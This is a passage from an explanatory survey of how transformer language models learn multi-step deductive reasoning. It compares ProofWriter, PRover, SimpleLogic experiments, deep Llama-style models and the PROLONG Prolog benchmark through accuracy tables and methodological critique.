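To train the iterative model, Tafjord and colleagues turned each theory into a series of examples. A theory with three conclusions gives four examples. The first has the original theory as input and the first conclusion as the target, the second adds that conclusion to the theory and has the second conclusion as the target, and so on until the target is "None". The conclusions are in random order, except that each comes after the ones it depends on.

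### Proofs at depths seen in training

The table compares PRover with the all-at-once ProofWriter, both trained and tested on questions up to depth 5. All figures are percentages, and a proof counts as correct only if the answer is also correct.

| Depth | PRover answers | PRover proofs | ProofWriter answers | ProofWriter proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
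| 2 | 98.8 | 84.8 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 72.4 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 99.3 | 86.4 |
| All questions | 99.3 | 87.1 | 99.2 | 96.2 |

Both systems have the same answer accuracy at depth 5, and it hardly changes with depth. Proof accuracy falls steadily as depth increases, and the two systems end up 21 points apart. Answer accuracy alone would not show this gap, or that PRover's proofs were wrong a third of the time.

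Part of PRover's drop comes from exact-match scoring, because a deeper proof has more arrows to get right. On average, PRover found six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof. If it had missed arrows independently at that rate, only about 34% of the proofs would have been complete, since (6/7)⁷ ≈ 0.34. But 65.1% were complete, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of proofs, many of which must be wrong in several places.

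The comparison between the systems is uneven, partly because ProofWriter only has to output the word "None" for an unprovable query, whereas PRover has to reproduce the failed branch. This probably inflates ProofWriter's lead when all questions are counted, because more than 40% of them have no proof. It has little effect at depth 5, where Qu and colleagues' counts imply that only 69 of the 2,003 questions are unprovable.

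ProofWriter has 11 billion parameters and PRover about 355 million. Qu and colleagues' system, IBR, uses the same RoBERTa base as PRover but builds the proof backwards from the query, one sentence at a time. It got 81.7% of the depth-5 proofs right, which suggests that building a proof step by step can close much of the gap between PRover and ProofWriter without a larger model.

Proofs also take more training data to learn than answers do. With 10,000 training questions instead of 70,000, PRobr still answered 99.9% of the test questions correctly, but its proof accuracy fell from 88.8% to 72.4%.

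### Proofs at greater depths

Tafjord and colleagues next trained an all-at-once model on questions up to depth 3 and tested it up to depth 5. They compared it with an iterative model trained on theories from the datasets with maximum depths of 0 to 3. These are the closed-world results for provable questions, in percent.

| Depth | All-at-once answers | All-at-once proofs | Iterative answers | Iterative proofs |
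|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once model's proof accuracy drops before its answer accuracy does. At depth 4, one level deeper than it was trained on, it got 95.4% of the answers right but only 69.9% of the proofs. In the open-world version, at depth 5, it got 93.7% of the answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs. The iterative model got 98.8% of the answers and 86.4% of the proofs right on the same questions.

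A smaller model can transfer better to deeper problems than a larger one when judged by its answers, but worse when judged by its proofs. At depth 5, an all-at-once model with 770 million parameters got 92.3% of the closed-world answers right, almost 20 points more than the large model, but only 12.4% of the proofs, less than half the large model's share. PRobr, trained on questions up to depth 2, also did better on answers than on proofs. It answered 99.9% of the questions in the deepest dataset correctly but proved only 74.5%.

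Training on proofs can improve a model's answers. PRover models trained to depths 0, 1 and 2 scored 68.7%, 73.7% and 89.6% on the answers in the deepest dataset, about 15, 10 and 6 points more than Clark and colleagues' classifiers. IBR only equalled the classifier's score at depth 0, so training on proofs does not guarantee better transfer.

Depths 4 and 5 were probably not entirely new to the iterative model, which qualifies its results there. A dataset's depth limit applies only to its questions, and its theories can have deeper conclusions. In the depth-3 dataset, some theories have conclusions at depth 7 in the closed-world version and depth 6 in the open-world version. The all-at-once model trained only on the selected questions, but the iterative model trained on every conclusion of its theories.

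These maximum depths cover the whole dataset, including its test theories, and Tafjord and colleagues don't report how many theories reach them. Such theories are probably uncommon, because the average closed-world theory in the depth-3 dataset has 5.1 conclusions, and a theory needs at least five to have one at depth 5. The iterative model may still have been trained on some fourth and fifth steps, so its scores at those depths can't be treated as purely zero-shot.

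Each output of the iterative model covers one rule application, so a deeper proof only requires more rounds and a longer theory. Its results show that a reliable single step can be repeated many times without errors accumulating. On the depth-5 dataset in a closed world, it derived exactly the right set of conclusions for 93.9% of the theories, compared with 44.6% for a model that listed them all at once. The procedure is less efficient because it derives everything it can before using the question, and the growing theory can exceed T5's input limit.

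### Asking the model about its own steps

An all-at-once proof may contain steps that the model would reject if given them separately. Tafjord and colleagues checked for this by turning each step into a new question. If a proof stated that Fact 1 and Rule 1 imply "Bob is rough", they gave ProofWriter only those two sentences and asked whether Bob is rough. A proof counted as verified if the model confirmed every step. In closed-world theories the check is only partial, because a condition such as "not kind" depends on what can be proved from the rest of the theory.

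For the model trained to depth 5, almost all correct proofs passed. For the closed-world model trained to depth 3, the share of questions with a correct and verified proof was 93.2% at depth 3, 66.7% at depth 4 and 13.8% at depth 5. In the open-world version it was 16.4% at depth 5.

The figure of 13.8% reflects two failures. Only 27.4% of the depth-5 proofs matched a gold proof, and about half of those then failed the check. Tafjord and colleagues attribute the second failure to wrong intermediate conclusions. ProofWriter is almost perfect on one-step questions with no irrelevant sentences, so when it rejects a step from an otherwise correct proof, the conclusion written for that step is usually wrong. In such cases the model cited the right facts and rules in the right arrangement but misstated what followed from them. Exact match missed these errors because it ignores intermediate conclusions.

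*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a simple formal notation. The proofs often contained steps that the same models identified as faulty when given those inferences in isolation.

The self-check measures whether a model confirms its own proof steps, which is useful evidence about their validity. It can't show that the steps led to the answer. The all-at-once model writes its answer before the proof, so the written proof cannot have influenced the answer, but a flawless proof would still pass the self-check.

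### Are iterative proofs faithful by definition?

Tafjord and colleagues claim that the iterative model's proofs are faithful "by definition", because they consist of inferences that the model actually made. For the same reason, they count these proofs as always verified. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing claims of built-in transparency, and this one holds for only part of the procedure.

It holds for the link between the conclusions and the answer, a link the all-at-once model lacks. The program finds the answer by searching the list of conclusions, so a statement the model never wrote cannot make the answer true. If the query is "Bob is green" and that statement is missing from the list, the answer is false or unknown, whatever the network computed internally.

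The claim is much weaker within a single step. The model reads the whole theory and writes its conclusion before citing the supporting sentences, so it may not have used them. When it writes "Bob is green" and cites "Bob is rough", it may have relied on that sentence or worked directly from "Bob is big", which is still in the theory.

The scores in the last table suggest that the iterative model sometimes reaches a true conclusion but gives support for it that matches no gold proof. The model can answer a provable question correctly only if it has written the relevant conclusion. At depth 1 it did so for 99.8% of the questions, but its proof matched a gold proof for only 95.4%. At depth 5 the difference was 11 percentage points.

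*FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) gives an example of the opposite error, a false conclusion with a sensible citation. ProofWriter concluded that Chris is quiet from "Chris is blue" and a rule that blue people are quiet. After Sanyal, Singh and Ren added "Steve is blue", it cited the same two sentences but concluded that Dave is quiet, although no sentence mentioned Dave. The example shows that a sentence the model does not cite can affect an inference step, but it does not show how often this happens, because they chose theories on which the model had already made errors.

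An iterative proof therefore accurately records which conclusions the model wrote and in what order. Testing whether each citation reflects how the model reached its conclusion would require an experiment on the cited sentences.

### Proofs for hand-written rules

Tafjord and colleagues also tested the systems on Birds and Electricity, two sets of hand-written rules from Clark and colleagues' transfer tests, without training them on either set.

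| System | Training depth | Answers (%) | Proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | up to 5 | 86.5 | 80.5 |
| ProofWriter, all at once | up to 5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | up to 3 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The iterative model has a clear lead, and it gave a correct proof for every question it answered correctly. However, by Qu and colleagues' count, only 1,736 of the 5,270 questions are provable. For the rest, ProofWriter's correct output is "None", so its proof score mostly measures whether it avoids applying rules whose conditions are not met. PRover again had the harder task of reproducing a failed branch.

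The difference in training depth may also have helped the iterative model. Electricity 4 supplies about 80% of the questions, and on that set Clark and colleagues' classifier did better when trained to depth 3 than to depth 5. Tafjord and colleagues did not test an all-at-once model trained to depth 3 on these rules, so the iterative method may not explain all of the lead of more than 12 points in proof accuracy.

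Success on hand-written rules did not extend to freer wording. Sanyal and colleagues tested an iterative ProofWriter trained only on template English, and it answered 62.1% of the questions correctly on ParaRules, whose theories crowdworkers had reworded.

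## The same kind of problem sampled in a different way

Deeper proofs and reworded rules differ visibly from the problems a model trained on. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) changed only how they sampled the problems, keeping the vocabulary, sentence templates and range of depths the same. This should not affect a model that has learned deduction, because a correct procedure gives the right label however the problem was sampled. Yet a BERT model's accuracy on the deepest problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3%. This is the strongest evidence against treating a high test score as proof that a classifier has learned deduction.

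### A small space of problems

Zhang and colleagues named their problems SimpleLogic. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150. It has at least one fact, and at most four rules for each adjective it uses, so the largest problems have 120 rules. The rules are definite clauses, meaning that each has one to three conditions, a single conclusion and no negation. The query names one adjective and is labelled under the closed-world assumption. Depths range from 0 to 6.

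The rules don't depend on the ordinary meanings of the adjectives, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Under one rule in the paper's illustration, for example, Alice is evil if she is smart. The test also contains no unfamiliar wording.

### BERT could solve every problem in principle

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT has enough capacity for the task. For a BERT with *n* layers, some setting of the parameters solves every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most *n* − 2 steps. BERT-base has 12 layers, so it could solve problems that need up to 10 steps.

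The proof builds forward chaining into the network:

1. The first layer turns each rule into a record with three conditions and a conclusion. Each entry holds a code for its adjective and a truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, the layer fills the gaps with conditions that are always true. Facts become rules whose conditions are always true.
2. Each middle layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, every condition finds conclusions with the same code and copies their truth value. If several rules share that conclusion, attention favours one that is already true.
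3. The layer then adds up the three copied values and decides whether the rule's conclusion holds.
4. The last layer reads off the truth value of the query.

The copied values are not exactly 0 or 1. They lie between 0.8 and 1 for an established condition and between 0 and 0.2 for any other. If *s* is their sum, the new value of the conclusion is

10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)].

Three established conditions give a sum of at least 2.4, which makes the value 1. If any condition is missing, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, which makes the value 0. A conclusion therefore becomes true only when all its conditions hold.

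Zhang and colleagues programmed this network, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. The theorem rules out a lack of capacity as the reason when a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, but it does not show that training would find the programmed parameters.

### Rules first or labels first

Sampling uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems would give almost no variety, because more than 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two methods that vary the size of the problems. Both can produce the following example, which is theirs with adjectives in place of letters. Alice is big and round, and there are three rules:

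- Big people are rough.
- Big and round people are blue.
- Young and big people are kind.

With the rules-first method, the generator picks the facts and rules at random. Forward chaining then proves that Alice is also rough and blue, but not that she is young or kind. The generator picks one of the six adjectives as the query and gives it the label just computed.

With the labels-first method, the generator starts by randomly labelling "big", "round", "rough" and "blue" as true and "young" and "kind" as false. It makes "big" and "round" the facts and then picks random rules that agree with the labels. It cannot use "big people are kind" because that would make "kind" provable. "Young and big people are kind" is acceptable because nothing makes Alice young.

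In larger problems, the labels-first generator arranges the adjectives in levels. Each adjective above the lowest level gets a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same label as the adjective. The generator then adds random rules, leaving out any that would make a false adjective provable. As a result, a false adjective can come at the end of a long chain of rules that looks like a proof but doesn't start from the facts.

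Either method can generate any SimpleLogic problem. They differ only in how often they generate each one.

### Accuracy across the two samples

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 for each depth, and trained a separate BERT-base model on each method's problems. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
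|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Unlike the RuleTaker tests, these test sets contain no proofs deeper than those in training. The model trained on labels-first problems was more accurate in-distribution but transferred worse, with accuracy dropping to 53.0% at depth 2. Its accuracy then rose with depth, so long chains can't fully explain the poor transfer. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, suggest a possible reason for the rise. They noticed that the share of false queries in SimpleLogic increases with depth, and that one of their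 own models trained on labels-first problems answered "false" too often.

Enström and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. Their rules-first model scored 95.9% at depth 6 on rules-first problems and 50.0% on labels-first problems.

Training on both kinds of problem did not fully remedy this. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that way, and it scored 95.6% at depth 6 on a mixture of the two. But when they altered the labels-first generator slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, the model scored 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6.

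Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that BERT has not learned to reason. The results show that it did not learn a procedure that works for all of SimpleLogic, but it may still have learned some deduction. The rules-first model scored 96.0% on labels-first problems at depth 3, which would be surprising if it relied on surface cues alone. It could have learned to follow short chains and to fall back on cues when chains became too long.

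### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to surface cues, which they call statistical features. Their main example is the number of rules. SimpleLogic has no negation as failure, so entailment is monotonic, which links the number of rules to the label.

With the facts and the query fixed, adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable, but never the reverse. So across many problems, the share of provable queries can only rise or stay the same as we add random rules. In the rules-first data, 49.9% of queries were provable in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in problems with 80 rules. A model that answered "true" whenever a problem had many rules would do much better than chance on the larger problems.

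This argument depends on the rules being chosen at random, so it doesn't strictly apply to labels-first problems, where the rules have to fit the labels. Zhang and colleagues still found a similar upward trend in those problems, though with a different shape.

Other features can even correlate positively with provability in one sample and negatively in the other. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet generated new problems with both methods and measured how strongly various features correlated with whether the query was provable. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

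| Feature | Rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Number of times the query's adjective appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |

If a model learned from rules-first problems that frequent mentions of the query's adjective suggest "true", that cue would be almost useless on labels-first problems. If it also learned that many facts suggest "true", that cue would mislead it there. Relying on these cues would explain why accuracy falls when the sampling method changes, but the correlations alone don't show which cues a model uses.

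### Balancing one feature

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data. For each number of rules up to 80, half the queries were provable, and the mix of problem sizes stayed the same as in the original. Discarding the surplus would have cut the problems with 80 rules from 2,322 to 339, so they first generated ten times as many problems as they needed. The table gives accuracy at depth 6, in percent.

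| Trained on | Rules first | Balanced rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced rules first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model's accuracy fell by about seven points on the balanced problems, which came from the same generator, so the model must have relied partly on the number of rules or something closely tied to it. Training on balanced data raised accuracy on labels-first problems by almost 11 points, but most of the gap remained. When Enström and colleagues repeated the comparison, accuracy rose by about seven points, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

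Other features still predict the label after this balancing. Average rule length does, for example, because rules with three conditions apply less often than rules with one. Combinations of features predict the label better. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the queries were provable. This rose to 97.5% when the average rule length also fell within a narrow range, and to 99.1% when the problem also had exactly 58 rules.

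Balancing a stronger predictor requires generating more problems. Suppose a share *p* of a group's queries is provable, where *p* is more than half. To keep the group's size and make half its queries unprovable, the generator must produce at least 1/[2(1 − *p*)] times as many problems. For the three groups above, this is about 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is computationally infeasible, and some features may be too complex for anyone to identify.

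The estimate applies to generating problems and discarding the surplus, but a dataset's design can also weaken some cues. Sanyal and colleagues adapted labels-first sampling for RobustLR and used negation to control the balance of true and false statements within each theory. If every theory has as many true statements as false ones, the number of rules in a theory doesn't help predict a statement's label. RuleTaker also pairs statements with their negations, so the number of rules is probably a weaker cue there than in SimpleLogic. Features of the query itself could still reveal the label.

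For some tasks, a well-chosen training sample may be enough for a model to handle problems sampled in other ways. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports experiments on finding paths through a graph, which is similar to chaining rules that have one condition each. A model trained on an even mix of search distances was nearly perfect on problems from all three sampling methods. But when the training distances stopped at 12, the model succeeded at distances of 13 and 14 and no further.

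The order of the rules can also act as a cue, although it doesn't affect which conclusions follow. In *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, Bao, Peng and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a dataset with unshuffled rules. It scored 99.7% on new problems with unshuffled rules but 50.3% on a larger dataset with shuffled rules. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the order, but the shuffled dataset also has about ten times as many entities and more than three times as many relations, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from shuffling.

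### Training on whole proofs or single steps

BERT had to give its label without writing any steps, so Enström and colleagues tested whether training on proofs would help. They used BART, a text-generating transformer similar in size to BERT, in two ways.

The first model wrote a whole proof that ended in "true" or "false", but it still failed to transfer. Trained on rules-first problems, it scored 78.1% at depth 6 on problems of the same kind and 63.4% on labels-first problems. It also did better when the number of rules was balanced in its training data, which suggests that it was still using the number of rules as a cue.

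The second model worked one step at a time, like the iterative version of ProofWriter, but it only chose the next rule, and an ordinary program applied it. If the chosen rule didn't apply, the program made the model choose again, though this rarely happened. Whichever sample the model trained on, it scored at least 99.8% overall on every test set. More than 99% of its proofs had no faulty or missing steps. Its most common error was to cite a rule that wasn't in the problem, usually because it left out a condition or substituted a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless".

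Single steps probably help because they make the cues less useful. A model may be able to guess from the number of rules whether a query is provable, but not which rule applies next. However, the two models differed in other ways too. The first wrote whole proofs backwards from the query and the second wrote single steps forwards from the facts, and only the second had a program to keep track of what it had derived. The experiment shows that the complete system transfers across samples, but doesn't isolate the effect of writing single steps.

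### Deeper networks that answer without written steps

Vompa and Tammet asked whether a transformer could learn to transfer while still answering directly. They trained small Llama-style models from scratch on rules-first problems up to depth 6. The basic model had eight layers and about 2.2 million parameters. It received symbols instead of English sentences, with tags marking facts, conditions and conclusions.

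They balanced the unprovable queries in their data by the number of forward-chaining rounds. Zhang and colleagues had balanced them by how far a backward search got, which left most of these problems with short forward chains.

Vompa and Tammet then made three changes to the training:

- **Paired problems.** They matched problems with near copies that had the opposite label. To make a provable query unprovable, for example, a program removed rules or facts and added others that kept the surface statistics similar. The correlation between the number of rules and the label fell from 0.28 to 0.02.
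- **Two-way reading.** Llama-style models normally relate each symbol only to earlier ones. The change let them relate every part of the problem to every other part, as BERT already does.
- **Joint training on derivations.** The model learned to give a direct answer and, separately, to write out the forward-chaining steps. The direct answer had no access to the written steps.

The table gives accuracy on labels-first problems, in percent. Except in the last row, the models answered directly.

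| Model | Depths 0 to 6 | Depths 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, none of the changes | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| 8 layers, paired problems and two-way reading | 65.6 | 53.9 |
| 8 layers, all three changes | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| 16 layers, all three changes | 96.6 | 60.3 |
| 32 layers, all three changes | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| 128 layers, all three changes | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| 128 layers, all three changes, with written steps | 99.9 | 98.3 |

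Joint training on derivations made the largest difference, and without it extra layers did not help. A 32-layer model with only the other two changes scored 61.6% at depths 0 to 6, less than an 8-layer model with the same changes. When Vompa and Tammet used paired problems without the other changes, the 8-layer model's accuracy on ordinary rules-first problems fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. They suggest that a model that depends on cues may have nothing left to learn from once the cues are gone.

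The 128-layer model had no labels-first problems in its training data, yet without writing any steps it correctly answered almost all of those up to depth 6. It also scored 100.0% on problems from a generator like the altered one on which BERT had failed. These results contradict the broadest reading of the 2022 study, that a transformer trained on problems sampled one way will almost inevitably fail on problems sampled another way.

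The narrower finding, that training on labels alone can produce high in-distribution accuracy without transfer, still stands. The basic 8-layer model showed the same failure, scoring 87.9% on rules-first problems and 56.8% on labels-first ones. The successful models learned from derivations, which give far more information than a label, and they needed many layers. On labels-first problems up to depth 6, direct answers were consistently within one percentage point of the accuracy of answers with written steps only in models with at least 48 layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network would need eight.

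BERT's accuracy on labels-first problems averages 88% over depths 0 to 6, slightly above the 85.7% of the improved 8-layer model. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because BERT had prior training on ordinary text and its test problems did not have the new balance of unprovable queries. The effects of the three changes are therefore clearest in comparisons among Vompa and Tammet's own models.

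Transfer to greater depths was also less complete. Accuracy at depths 7 to 12 did not rise steadily with model size, as the 64-layer model scored 81.8% and the 96-layer model 77.8%. When the deeper problems had up to 60 adjectives instead of 30, the 128-layer model scored 78.0% with direct answers and 83.0% with written steps.

Vompa and Tammet looked for signs of forward chaining by checking at which layer the correct answer became readable from the network's internal activity. For rules with three conditions, the answer became readable after about as many layers as the problem's depth, as expected from forward chaining. For rules with one condition, it became readable sooner, perhaps because the model combined rules. For instance, it could combine "big people are rough" and "rough people are green" into "big people are green" before checking whether Alice is big. The truth values of intermediate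 conclusions were also easier to read in models with more layers. This evidence is correlational, and Vompa and Tammet caution that a model may combine several methods.

Other work also finds that answering without written steps requires more training data and deeper models as chains grow. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions that require combining two to four pieces of information. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew linearly.

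Reusing the same layers can give a network more steps, and Zhang and colleagues' construction does this by repeating the same parameters across its reasoning layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that models with repeated layers could handle chains longer than those in training if they ran for more rounds, but that too many rounds made their predictions worse. Vompa and Tammet's single layer, repeated eight times, scored 95.9% on labels-first problems up to depth 6, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers of the same type, but both scored 63.4% at depths 7 to 12.

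Vompa and Tammet also gave the problems to general open models with about 30 billion parameters, with one worked example in the prompt. The models' accuracy on labels-first problems was close to chance from depth 2 onwards when they had to answer directly. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both kinds of problem when it could write out its steps.

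## Recent reasoning models on long chains of rules

Outside researchers can't tell which kinds of problem are new to the Claude, GPT or DeepSeek models, so the researchers generate fresh problems and make them harder until accuracy falls. The difficulty at which it falls shows how much deduction a model can do reliably, but not how well the model transfers to a new kind of problem, because it may have been trained on similar ones.

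*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) applied this method to proofs far longer than RuleTaker's. Its benchmark, PROLONG, appeared in October 2026 and has 2,400 questions with depths from 0 to 22. At depth 20, the best model tested scored 67%, where guessing would score 50%. The best models score close to 100% on two other 2026 benchmarks that reach depths of 20 or more. Much of this difference arises because the amount of work involved in a depth of 20 varies between benchmarks.

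### How PROLONG builds a problem

Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A rule in the style of PROLONG looks like this:

`access(Person, System) :- approved(System, Person), trained(Person).`

It means that a person may access a system if the system is approved for that person and the person has had training. The person and the system appear in opposite orders in the conclusion and the first condition, so a model has to track which is which. The actual problems use meaningless names such as `p` and `o1`. Al-Negheimish and colleagues chose Prolog over English to avoid ambiguous wording and to stop models from using world knowledge.

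The generator works backwards from a query:

1. It picks a goal, such as `access(alice, payroll)`, and writes a rule that concludes it.
2. It treats each condition of that rule as a new goal and writes a rule for that too. At least one branch reaches the chosen depth, and the others stop at random depths.
3. It ends every branch with a fact.
4. It copies all the facts for a second query, such as `access(bob, portal)`, and spoils one of the copies. For example, `trained(bob)` might become `trained(carol)`, which leaves the second query without a proof.
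5. It shuffles the rules and facts.

Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query, so the number of rules and other statistical features of the program can't predict the label. Each even-numbered depth has 100 programs, and so 200 questions.

Each goal matches only one rule, so a solver never reaches a dead end and can't take a shortcut. Other generators don't guarantee this. In a November 2026 audit, *Certify What You Plant* found that depth-5 problems in FLD×2, a collection of generated logic problems, have only about two steps that every proof must include.

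The proofs branch, and their size grows much faster than their depth, though Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe them as simple chains because they need no backtracking. The table gives medians.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

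Proving a query at depth 22 requires all of the roughly 2,400 rules. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 97% of the time would complete about half of all 22-step proofs. To complete half the proofs with 2,425 rule applications, it could make only about one error per 3,500 applications.

### Accuracy from depth 0 to depth 22

The eight models, which date from February to April 2026, are GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The prompt specified an answer of 1 if the query could be proved and 0 otherwise, which made the closed-world convention explicit.

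All eight models started close to 100% accuracy. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. Most of the other models were near chance beyond depth 10. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier version of the work by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, reported that every model eventually fell to chance, but GPT-5.5's 67% at depth 20 is clearly above chance.

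The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. The Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, so their scores partly reflect the limit. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged under 20,000 tokens at every depth, so the limit rarely affected their scores. But just copying out the rules and facts in a depth-22 proof would take over 30,000 tokens. These models typically answered without writing the full derivation, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues don't report whether they would do better if made to write more.

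PROLONG tests what a model can deduce in its own text. A model that could run code would have an easy alternative, because the standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest programs in about half a second.

### Correcting the 67% for guessing

Suppose a model solves a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of its guesses right. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1. GPT-5.5's accuracy at depth 20 was 67%, which would mean it solved about a third of the questions (*k* = 0.34). With only 200 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of about 60% to 74% for the accuracy and about 21% to 47% for *k*.

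As depth increased, however, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" increasingly often rather than guessing evenly. GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. The table shows two hypothetical models that reach 67% in different ways.

| Hypothetical model | Provable queries correct (%) | Unprovable queries correct (%) | All correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 34% of each kind and tosses a coin for the rest | 67 | 67 | 67 |
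| Solves 34% of the provable queries and answers "unprovable" to everything else | 34 | 100 | 67 |

The correction gives 34% for both models, but for the second this figure applies only to the provable queries. That model answers every unprovable query correctly without having to find the missing fact.

More generally, let *p* and *u* be the shares of provable and unprovable queries that a model solves, and let *g* be the share of unsolved queries that it answers with "unprovable". Its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) on provable queries and *u* + (1 − *u*)*g* on unprovable ones. Averaging the two and rearranging gives

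2*a* − 1 = *g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × *u*.

The corrected score is thus a weighted average of the two shares, and the weights depend on the model's bias. The more the model tends to answer "unprovable", the less the score depends on how many unprovable queries it solved.

Accuracy on one kind of query can be misleading. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91 of the 100 unprovable queries right, but it also called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable. Its overall accuracy was therefore at most 47%, and it showed no ability to tell the two kinds apart.

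Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are effectively giving up. Another explanation is that a provable query needs every branch of the proof to succeed, so a model that overlooks a single fact will conclude that no proof exists. It would then wrongly answer "unprovable" more often than "provable", even if it never gave up or guessed.

### Separating depth from length

Deeper PROLONG problems are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length. A regression on the original results attributed nearly all of the decline to length, but the two measures are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects reliably.

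Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10 and asked queries of several depths about each. For example, the program that supports `access(alice, payroll)` can also answer the much simpler query `trained(alice)`. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models on 600 of these questions. The table gives the four models' average accuracy and the median program lengths in tokens.

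| Depth of query | Original programs: accuracy (%) | Original programs: length | Shared programs: accuracy (%) | Shared programs: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 197 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 351 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,329 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, accuracy was almost 14 points lower in the longer programs. For queries about the same programs, accuracy fell 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. Both length and depth therefore affect accuracy. At depth 10, where the two sets of programs are similar in length, the scores were nearly equal.

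In a new regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in length multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.58, and a one-standard-deviation increase in depth by about 0.70. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call the two effects comparable. The comparison depends on how much each measure varied in this experiment, and length varied only among programs with the same maximum depth.

The depth effect includes the effect of proof size, because a deeper query still needs many more rule applications. The length effect includes distraction from irrelevant rules, because a shallow query leaves most of the program unused. The experiment stops at depth 10 and leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't explain those models' declines at greater depths.

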